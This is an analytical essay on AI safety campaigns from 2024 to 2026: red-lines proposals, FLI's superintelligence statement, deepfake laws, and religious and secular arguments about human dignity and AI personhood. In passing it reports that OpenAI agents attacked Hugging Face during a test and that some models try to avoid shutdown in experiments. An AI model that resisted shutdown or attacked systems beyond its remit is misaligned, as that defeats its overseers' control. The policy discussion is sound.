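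Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which also began with a few scientists from rival powers. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so it has reason to flatter them. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because Pugwash met for six years before the 1963 test ban and the dialogues have had only three, though the scientists in London expected serious damage within a year.

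## September and October 2025: red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five red lines for AI, but no government adopted the list. In September 2025 a larger and more varied group asked governments to negotiate red lines themselves by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a demand for a ban on superintelligence, with no deadline.

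### The call at the United Nations

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and a non-profit called The Future Society organised the call. The signatories want an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

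More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates, according to the press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). In 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company. Another signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, had experience of enforcing a ban, having run the international body that inspects chemical weapons.

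The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not use the word "extinction". An organiser explained in a forum post that the aim was the broadest possible coalition, and that the word had "more costs than benefits". The call warns instead that people may find it harder and harder to keep meaningful control of AI. Early signatories had advised that policymakers and the public would find this more concrete, and losing control would come before most of the worst outcomes anyway.

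### Which lines governments might draw

The call doesn't list any red lines. The organisers give examples on the campaign's website but say they don't endorse any in particular.

| Subject | What governments could forbid |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Letting AI make launch decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Killing people without meaningful human control |
| Surveillance | Mass surveillance and social scoring |
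| Impersonation | AI that lets users believe it is human |
| Children | AI-made sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with AI that out-persuades human experts |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop them |
| Self-replication | AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation |
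| Shutdown | AI that people couldn't switch off at once after losing control of it |

Several of these rules would be fairly easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine by asking it, and that rule would help people tell humans from machines. The shutdown rule is much harder to check, because a developer would have to prove that a system could not evade shutdown in circumstances nobody has yet seen.

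Much would also depend on the wording. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had released them, so a rule against "uncontrolled release" might not have covered the attack.

One critic on the forum LessWrong complained that the call left open the central question of what the lines were. Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, replied that the call was "intentionally broad" because exact wording is finicky and has to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. That is reasonable, since diplomats rarely adopt a text written by outsiders, but the broad wording also made the call easy to sign. We can't tell from Pachocki's signature whether OpenAI would accept a limit on AI that improves itself.

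### The deadline in December 2026

With weeks left, governments have not reached the agreement. The call demands red lines that are in operation by the end of 2026, but the organisers' own plan, even if it had fully succeeded, would only have started treaty talks by then. They hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them.

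The organisers held six workshops in five countries in six months and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of over 140 experts and leaders in London on 4 December 2025. The organisers report that participants at every workshop raised the same six subjects: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is mildly encouraging, although people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are likely to have similar concerns.

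The organisers lacked a government willing to lead. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, pointed out that Britain had started the AI safety summits and that Costa Rica and Spain had organised the UN's new dialogue on AI, then asked, "Who could be the champion now?" The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the summit in India in February 2026. Their later account of progress mentions a workshop during that summit, but no endorsement.

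The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The next is scheduled for May 2027, months after the deadline, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In the week of the Geneva meeting, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

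In September, UN rights chief Volker Türk called at the Human Rights Council for agreed red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that AI risks should be managed through a multilateral framework with independent oversight. But President Trump told the same Assembly that he would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

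The next day, two heads of AI companies asked the Security Council for international safety standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, a ban very close to one of the campaign's examples. The American delegate opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

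Autonomous weapons were the best candidate for an early success, because diplomats had already spent more than a decade on them. In November they settled for two more years of work, and Max Tegmark of FLI complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that governments thought it enough to keep talking "for the 14th year". Three days after those talks ended, Guterres asked for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if governments meet his request, they will probably miss the campaign's deadline by most of a year.

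Fifteen months can be enough time to agree a treaty. The organisers cite the ban on anti-personnel landmines as proof that determined smaller countries can act without the great powers. Canada started that process in October 1996, and governments signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The comparison works for rules about how people use AI, since a group of countries could ban undisclosed chatbots or AI surveillance within their own borders. It is much weaker for rules about what developers may build, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

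Anthropic drew red lines of its own in early 2026. Its $200 million contract with the American defence department ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that act entirely on their own, and the company would not drop either limit. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits. But a contract covers only one supplier, and the department can look for another.

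### Thirty words on superintelligence

FLI released its statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable. A Vatican appeal had set nearly the same conditions the month before.

A short preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It also lists the signatories' worries, including people becoming economically obsolete, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security and possibly extinction.

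FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition: AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The difference could decide whether the ban covers a given system. For example, a system that beats the best human at 600 out of 1,000 kinds of intellectual work would be superintelligent by the press release's definition but not by the preamble's. Neither definition makes clear whether "all humans" means each person separately or everybody working together, which would be a much higher bar.

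A ban on development would also be difficult to apply, because regulators would have to act before there was a system to test. They would have to predict whether a training run, or a project to automate AI research, was likely to produce superintelligence.

### Who would judge scientific consensus

FLI doesn't say what body would decide when scientists agree, or how many of them would have to agree. One candidate now is the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in the summer of 2026. But Bengio, who signed the statement, co-chairs the panel, and AI companies would probably object to him as a judge of when the ban should end.

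A survey would avoid relying on a committee, but somebody would still have to choose whom to ask. Many of the companies' own researchers would own shares that gained value when the ban ended, but leaving them out would exclude much of the expertise. Somebody would also have to decide how low the estimated risk must be to count as a consensus on safety. If the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, some people would call that a consensus, and others would object that nobody would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing.

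Scientists usually reach consensus about something they can observe, such as a warming climate or the effects of a drug, but here they would have to agree on a forecast about a machine nobody had built. Bengio's own standard is very strict, since he wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Even ordinary tools such as kitchen knives would fail that test, so a signatory who applied it to AI might never agree to lift the ban.

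The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had proposed a more practical approach, the safety case, which a regulator could accept or reject for each system. FLI could have based its condition on safety cases, though fewer actors and bishops would probably have signed a more technical text.

### How anyone would measure public buy-in

"Strong public buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a favorable opinion poll. FLI also doesn't say which public it means. If Americans approved of superintelligence and Indians didn't, an American company could claim buy-in even though Indians would face the same risks.

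Poll results on AI also depend heavily on wording, as the differing estimates of support for a pause showed in 2023. A government that wanted to lift the ban could probably word a question to get the answer it needed.

Companies can also try to create buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, recalled hearing colleagues say that they had to sell the public on human-level AI, or people would be angry and wouldn't let them build it. Advertising could win public approval without making anybody safer, but that would not necessarily matter, because consensus on safety is also required. Public approval is a separate requirement because even a perfectly safe superintelligence could take over most human work, and FLI thinks people should have a say in whether that happens.

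### What a company would have to stop

On a narrow reading, the statement might not have required any company to stop anything in October 2025, because no one had superintelligence or a proven way to build it. Companies could have kept selling chatbots and training larger models, and the signatories were happy for them to develop AI for medicine or science. Companies that had announced superintelligence as their goal would have had to give it up, but they could have renamed the project and continued the same work.

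In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz offers a more useful reading, that nobody may do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, at least under present conditions. On this reading, the ban's effect depends on how close superintelligence is. Companies could continue almost as before if it is decades away, but if it is two years away, they would have to stop the largest training runs and any serious attempt to automate AI research.

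Mowshowitz points out that some of the ban's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence soon. By their own forecast, the ban would have done almost no harm for years. They could still have worried that officials would apply it too widely, since a cautious regulator might stop a lot of harmless research to be sure of stopping dangerous research.

One signatory thought the ban should also cover AI that only matches humans. He argued that anyone with such a system could make it superhuman by running it faster or making many copies. If he is right, a company could lawfully build human-level AI and then break the ban within weeks, leaving scientists and the public very little time to consider whether superintelligence should be built.

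### Whether it is a ban

Stuart Russell signed the statement but said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Companies must likewise show that a new drug is safe before they can sell it, and few people call that requirement a ban.

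FLI's staff were less careful and used the word "ban", which some journalists repeated. In the same press release, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". FLI's newsletter ran the headline *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Its *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* gives supporters posts to share that call for a ban on "reckless development".

Russell's description fits the condition of scientific consensus on safety, which is a safety requirement, though a vague one. It doesn't fit the condition of public buy-in, because the public could refuse a system that every scientist thought was safe. A drug company can also apply to an agency that publishes rules on what evidence it must provide. Until somebody creates an equivalent for AI, this prohibition would be a ban in practice, because developers would have no way to get permission.

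Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made the most detailed case against the statement. As Mowshowitz relates it, Ball argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". If some countries stopped, others would build superintelligence anyway. Stopping everyone would require an organisation with power over AI research everywhere, and Ball thought such unchecked power would itself be dangerous. He also couldn't see how safety research would proceed under a rule that forbade development until somebody had proved it safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. That surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed FLI had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

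Ball is right that the statement leaves out the hardest part, but his assumption that only an all-powerful world body could enforce a ban is weaker. Governments already restrict nuclear material through treaties and inspectors, without a world government, and others in the discussion noted that states often ban technologies they consider unsafe. Whether this would work for AI depends on inspectors being able to detect the dangerous work. They could probably find a huge data centre, but they would have much more trouble finding a new training method that needed only a small one.

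### Common knowledge as the purpose

The statement's defenders mostly accepted that it wasn't a policy. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ball that people can first establish that many of them care about an issue and then work out specific plans. Tegmark argued that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier to carry out.

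In the preamble, FLI also says it wants to make it common knowledge that more and more experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety gave a similar purpose for its 2023 extinction statement. The new statement adds a demand, and the Center for AI Safety, in its newsletter, credited the statement with calling for action as well as showing a consensus on the risks.

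The defence justifies the vague conditions, but it doesn't explain the word "prohibition". People who only wanted to register their opposition to a rush could have written that. By demanding a legal ban, FLI invited questions about enforcement that it hadn't prepared to answer. Mowshowitz welcomed the pause letter in 2023 but came to regret it, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. The statement could have the same effect, although it has no six-month timetable for opponents to later call a failed prediction.

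### Bishops, Bannon and the Sussexes

FLI gathered a much more varied group than in 2023. Besides Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the early signatories included the physicist Frank Wilczek, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two well-known figures on the American right, signed alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. Religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Stephen Fry and will.i.am attracted most of the press coverage.

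The Associated Press, in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, saw including Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The attempt made sense because FLI had little chance of persuading the White House through computer scientists alone. A year later, Trump was still telling the UN that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

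The signatories had different reasons. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous. Robinson thought pursuing them threatened the foundations of "our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans and grooms children, but products that do this are already on sale and the prohibition would not affect them. The signatories could all support a ban in 2025, but they might disagree about when to lift it, because someone who thinks superintelligence is immoral has no reason to change his mind when scientists declare it safe.

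Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not sign this one. Elon Musk did not sign either. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* notes that FLI quoted industry leaders on the statement's website even though they hadn't signed. FLI did count researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. The 2023 statement had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but signing this one would have meant asking governments to forbid what some of the company heads had announced as their goal.

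### Why the signature counts disagree

On the day of the release, a story by the news agency AFP, published in Space Daily as *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), reported more than 700 signatories. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* gave over 1,500, and FLI reported more than 15,000 later that day. The totals differed because FLI had collected prominent names in advance, and the count rose by the hour once the form was public. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, soon reported more than 29,000, and FLI's October newsletter gave almost 65,000.

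The figures from 2026 are harder to reconcile. In June, FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the statement. A copy of the statement's own website from 26 July showed 71,390. Signatures from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition, can't explain the gap, because the smaller total already includes 5,000 of them.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't explain the difference. The July copy probably preserved an old number, since 71,390 is slightly above the figure for the end of October 2025 and about what one would expect for early November. In that case, 134,015 is the better figure for mid-2026, and more than four times the total for the pause letter. The Ekō signatures may be less reliable than the rest. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plex (2025) noted that Ekō seemed to check them less thoroughly.

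News reports and FLI's own newsletter confirm that the statement came out on 22 October 2025. FLI's list dates it to 22 September, the day of the red lines call, and the press release is now dated 27 March 2026.

### The polls

FLI released a national American poll with the statement. In the press release it reported three main results:

- 64 per cent thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable;
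- 73 per cent supported robust regulation;
- 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

The press release doesn't include the questions or the number of respondents, and the wording of the main result varies. In the summary that circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe. The press release's version refers to scientific agreement, which is a weaker standard than proof and closer to FLI's own demand. Neither version mentions public buy-in, enforcement or the possible drawbacks of a ban. The poll is good evidence that most Americans want caution, but respondents weren't asked about FLI's proposal as a whole.

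Tegmark overstated the results when he said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, but the remainder includes everyone who was undecided and people who would welcome fast development under some regulation.

FLI commissioned another survey in February 2026. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters wanted human oversight of AI and companies held accountable for harm. Respondents chose between opposing statements, a format that tends to produce large majorities when one statement sounds reckless. Again, the poll shows what people prefer but not how much they would give up for it.

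### What governments did with the statement

None of the main AI powers adopted the prohibition in 2026. Trump rejected international control, and the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. China's ambassador told the Security Council he wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, none of which requires a ban on superintelligence.

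Some of the statement's leading signatories have since asked for something narrower. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says they want developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. An inspector could check whether a model has a network connection much more easily than anyone could decide whether the world's scientists have reached a consensus.

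## 2024 to 2026: letters on human identity and dignity

The March 2023 pause letter asked whether we should build minds that might "replace us", but didn't explain what would be wrong with that if everyone survived. From 2024 on, some of the people behind it signed texts that try to explain this. Their subjects range from fake nude pictures to whether an AI system could ever have rights.

### Copied faces and voices

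On 21 February 2024, a group led by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, released *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, supported it, according to Verdict's *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), funds the company behind the website that hosts the letter.

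Insurance Journal (2024) reported more than 400 signatories on the first morning. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported more than 850 two days later, and the total had reached 1,655 by January 2026. The pause letter had far more signatories, but this group was unusually varied. It included Stuart Russell, Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is heading towards superintelligence, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI. People who disagreed about extinction could agree about deepfakes because they were already hurting people.

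The signatories defined a deepfake as an AI-made voice, image or video that a reasonable person would take for real, and that is either non-consensual or grossly misleading. Slight retouching and obvious satire don't count. They asked for laws that would:

1. make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even if the children are fictional;
2. punish anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps to spread them;
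3. require developers and distributors to stop their products from making harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if users can get round the safeguards too easily.

The last demand explains the title. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate depends on whoever wrote the software and whoever distributes it. The signatories thought rules for creators were ineffective on their own, partly because the creators are often minors. But they didn't define "harmful" or say how easy is too easy. The demand would also be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back.

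They also suggested proving that real pictures are real. A camera could add a tamper-proof digital seal to each photograph, much as a website proves its identity to a browser, and anyone could check the seal with a free app. This would help newspapers and courts more than it would help the classmate, who is hurt even if everybody knows the picture is fake.

Most of the reasons given with the letter concern pornography, fraud and elections. The organisers cite a report that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 per cent of the people targeted were women. Two reasons relate more closely to identity. One is the need to "protect our ability to recognize real human beings", and the other is the fear that deepfakes will cut the connection between performers and their audiences. Buolamwini spoke of "biometric rights", meaning control over your own likeness.

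### What legislators have adopted

When the letter appeared, the United States had no federal law aimed at deepfakes. President Trump signed one, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. Anyone who knowingly publishes sexual images of a real person without consent, including AI-made ones, can now go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act meets much of the letter's second demand, but only for sexual images, so it doesn't cover uses such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call.

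Three weeks before the letter came out, Britain made it an offence to share a sexual deepfake. It has been an offence to make one since February 2026.

The first demand was already law in some places. Britain has treated realistic fake photographs of child abuse like real ones since 1994. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban images merely for appearing to show children, but prosecutors can still use a 2003 law against obscene images. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing AI-made obscene images at home, and the government appealed.

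American legislators have done less about the makers of the tools. In March 2024 Tennessee passed a law to protect people's voices from AI cloning. It covers companies whose product is mainly for copying people without permission, so it probably doesn't cover general image generators. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children, though that was not its main purpose.

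It is hard to credit the letter with any of these laws. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread on X a month earlier and alarmed politicians, and Tennessee's bill was already before its legislature. The letter's most distinctive idea, liability for toolmakers, is the one American law has adopted least.

### Who calls identity "sacred"

None of the scientists' texts discussed here calls human identity sacred. Pope Leo XIV uses the word most clearly in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message dated 24 January 2026 for the Catholic Church's annual day on communications: "Faces and voices are sacred." He reasoned that they reveal each person's "own unrepeatable identity" and that God gave them to us when he created us in his image. He did not call identity itself sacred, but his reasoning comes close to implying it.

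Leo XIV used the word "sacred" again that May in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or teaching letter to the whole Church. In it he quotes his predecessor Francis's conviction that "each human being is sacred and inviolable". Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* refers to "sacred boundaries regarding life and death", but that phrase is about machines killing people or depriving them of liberty.

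The pope and the scientists would disagree about some cases, such as an AI companion with an invented face. If its user knows it is a machine, it isn't a deepfake by the 2024 letter's definition, because it doesn't copy or mislead anyone. Leo still objects to such products because he thinks that a machine that simulates empathy and friendship intrudes on human relationships, and that people who spend their time with one lose the chance to meet others who are really different from themselves.

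His practical requests are much less distinctive, and an atheist could support all of them. He asked media companies to mark AI-made content clearly, regulators to protect people from becoming attached to chatbots, and schools to teach children how AI works.

### What sets human beings apart

The scientists' fullest statement on human worth is *Fraternity in the age of AI*, addressed to Pope Leo, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". A group of about 15 people convened by the Fratelli Tutti Foundation drafted it for a Vatican meeting and presented it on 12 September 2025. In LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), one of the drafters recounts that the group met online several times, then gathered at the Vatican and argued over the text line by line, including the meaning of "superintelligence" and the placement of commas. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and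 FLI's Max Tegmark attended in person, while Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed online.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who has mostly studied the harm that AI already does, was also there, and the text reflects that concern. The group asked for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public consents. It also told scientists and companies to listen to data workers and to communities that bear the material burden of AI. Critics of the pause letter had complained in 2023 that FLI ignored these people.

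According to the appeal, nobody may develop or use AI in ways that "threaten, diminish, or disqualify human life, dignity, or fundamental rights". The appeal describes human intelligence as a capacity for wisdom, moral reasoning and "orientation toward truth and beauty", and says that "artificial processing, however sophisticated" must not devalue it. A separate clause forbids AI that makes humanity "redundant, disenfranchised, devalued or replaceable".

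These words describe different losses. If a program translates as well as a translator, the price of her skill falls and she may become redundant, but her vote counts as much as before and her worth as a person is unchanged. A government can help her with money or retraining, but it can't order employers to ignore the cheaper program. Disenfranchisement is a political problem and calls for limits on who may hand public decisions to machines. Because the clause uses "devaluation" for all of these losses, it is hard to tell what a law based on it would forbid.

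They were more definite about a "right of humans to live free of AI". According to the LeggeZero account, this might mean that public services would have to offer a human being to anyone who wanted one, and could not penalise people for asking. A court could enforce such a rule, but it would be expensive, and the cost would grow as machines replaced more staff.

### Dignity with and without God

The religious argument starts from the Bible's claim that God created human beings in his image. In the encyclical, Leo distinguishes several kinds of dignity. Moral dignity depends on how people behave, social dignity on their living conditions and the respect others show them, and existential dignity on how they see their own worth. All three can rise and fall. He describes a deeper kind, ontological dignity, which every person has simply because they exist and God willed them to. It doesn't depend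 on ability, wealth or good behaviour, and nobody can lose it.

If Leo is right that people's worth never came from being clever, a clever machine can't reduce it. He fears that people will stop believing this. He warns that once we treat human beings as something to improve on or surpass, it becomes easier to accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy. He is referring to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, and to more radical related movements.

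People who don't believe in God need another foundation for human dignity. The best-known secular text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, states that all human beings are equal in dignity but does not explain why. That was part of its appeal, because people from very different traditions could agree on the rights without agreeing on the reasons. Leo praises the declaration, and he thinks reason alone can discover values that hold for everyone.

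Immanuel Kant gave the most influential secular reason for human dignity. He held that persons have dignity because they can reason and govern themselves by moral law. But a newborn baby can't do either, and if a machine could ever do both, Kant's argument would seem to apply to it as well. The Vatican appeal has the same problem when it describes human intelligence by its abilities. Its phrase "however sophisticated" is meant to rule out any comparison with machines, but the appeal gives no reason why sophistication could never matter.

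OCTAI's shorter *Oxford Open Letter on AI* avoids the problem. It comes from a group of theologians and AI practitioners and had 97 confirmed signatories in May 2026. Signatories affirm the worth of "every natural human person" and deny that intelligence makes an AI system morally equal to a human, "much less" divine. They don't rule out that something other than intelligence could make it equal. A philosopher who thinks moral status depends on feelings, and not on intelligence by itself, could agree with that denial.

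### Chatbots that pose as people

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought unions, churches and campaign groups together in New Orleans in January 2026 and published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in March. The declaration consists of 33 short principles, and signatories agree only with their "spirit". In the preamble, FLI warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions.

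It adds that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity, and it links to a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman argued in the post that people's best chance of surviving superintelligence might be to merge with the machines. That is a proposal to alter humanity, but he presented it as a way to avoid being replaced. He has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

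Two of the principles deal directly with telling people and machines apart. One requires clear labels on AI-made content that people could reasonably mistake for human work. Under the other, an AI system should identify itself as artificial, non-human and not a professional, and "should not claim experiences it lacks".

Requiring AI to identify itself is fairly simple, and some governments already do. Since January 2026, a California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines if a reasonable user might otherwise think they were human. The European Union's AI Act has required something similar of AI systems that talk to people since August 2026. Labelling content is harder because many people now write a draft with a chatbot and rewrite half of it, or do the reverse. The declaration has no rule for when such a text needs a label.

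The rule about experiences is hard to apply. A chatbot that claims to have gone hiking at the weekend is plainly making it up. If it claims to be sad, most researchers would call that false too, but nobody has a test that could settle it. A company could obey the rule by training its models to deny all feelings, but a model trained this way would deny having feelings even if it had them, so its denials would not be evidence that it had none.

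Leo wrote in the encyclical that the danger of simulated care is less that lonely people will mistake a chatbot for a person than that they may "gradually lose the very desire" for real relationships. Labels don't address this problem, because people in that position already know the companion is a machine. FLI's declaration comes closer to the pope's worry with a principle against products that cause addiction or attachment, but regulators would find it much harder to measure attachment than to check for a label.

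### Whether dignity rules out personhood for AI

Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law, as people and companies do. The texts differ over whether AI could have it, or deserve it:

| Text | Position on the status of AI |
|---|---|
| *Fraternity in the age of AI* (September 2025) | AI must remain a legal object and can never have personhood or "rights" |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) | No personhood, and nobody should design AI that deserves it |
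| *Oxford Open Letter on AI* | Intelligence doesn't make AI morally equal to humans |
| Nobel laureates' declaration (July 2026) | Nothing on the subject |

The dispute predates these letters. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. Their two main reasons were that a robot with the legal status of a human would hold human rights, including the right to dignity, and that the status of a company wouldn't fit either, because a company has people behind it who direct it. The European Commission never took up the idea. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against personhood for AI and animals.

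The LeggeZero account gives accountability as its first reason. If an AI system causes damage, its makers, sellers or users must answer for it, and personhood would let them blame the machine. The drafter mentions the AI "minister" that Albania had just announced to oversee public contracts. If it awarded one corruptly, there would be nobody to put on trial. The account's second reason is human dignity, because rights for AI would put algorithms on the same level as human beings.

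Concern about accountability does not fully explain FLI's opposition to AI personhood. A country could make AI systems legal persons but keep developers and users fully liable for everything the systems did, with compulsory insurance, and victims would lose nothing. FLI's declaration treats liability and personhood separately. Its "No Liability Shield" principle forbids people to use AI to escape legal responsibility, whatever the AI's legal status. If governments enforced that principle, personhood would no longer threaten accountability, yet FLI would still oppose it.

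The accountability argument is a good reason not to let a machine take the blame, but it doesn't justify denying AI all rights forever. A right not to be tormented, for example, would not relieve anyone of responsibility.

The idea of human dignity doesn't fill the gap. The special worth of every human being bears on how we should treat human beings, but implies nothing about how we should treat other things. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and companies have been legal persons for centuries, without making anybody's life less valuable. The drafters could answer that nobody confuses a river with a human, while a talking machine with rights might change how people see themselves. That is possible, but it is a prediction about psychology and doesn't follow from the idea of dignity.

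The best argument for refusing AI strong rights, which the LeggeZero drafter also mentions, is that a system with a right to exist could come into conflict with the people who need to switch it off. Bengio made this point more forcefully in December 2025, when he compared giving rights to advanced AI with giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. His reason was that some models already try to avoid shutdown in experiments. Another argument is that a company can copy a program a million times, and if each copy could vote or own property, people would soon be a minority. These are strong reasons to deny AI the same rights as people while nobody can reliably control it. They would weaken if researchers solved that problem, but the drafters in Rome refused rights permanently.

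### The case from sentience

Many philosophers think that moral status depends on sentience, the ability to feel pleasure or pain. They think a pig's suffering counts even though the pig can't reason like an adult human. They argue that what a being is made of is as irrelevant as its species, so a machine that could suffer would count too. If so, anyone who rules out all rights for AI in advance may be repeating the old mistake of denying that some group can really suffer because the denial is convenient.

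In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science published an open letter calling for much more research on consciousness. Its signatories wrote that AI systems with feelings were "no longer in the realm of science fiction". They wanted scientists to be able to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and didn't claim that any existing system was.

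A second letter, in February 2025, endorsed five principles by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas. Its more than 100 signatories included Stephen Fry, who later also signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Under the principles, organisations should study AI consciousness mainly to prevent mistreatment, and should try to build conscious systems only if that helps understanding and they have safeguards. They should proceed in stages, share what they learn unless it is dangerous, and avoid overconfident claims in either direction. Conscium, a company that works on machine consciousness, organised the letter. It has a commercial interest in the subject, but the principles seem unlikely to be a way of promoting its field because they would slow it.

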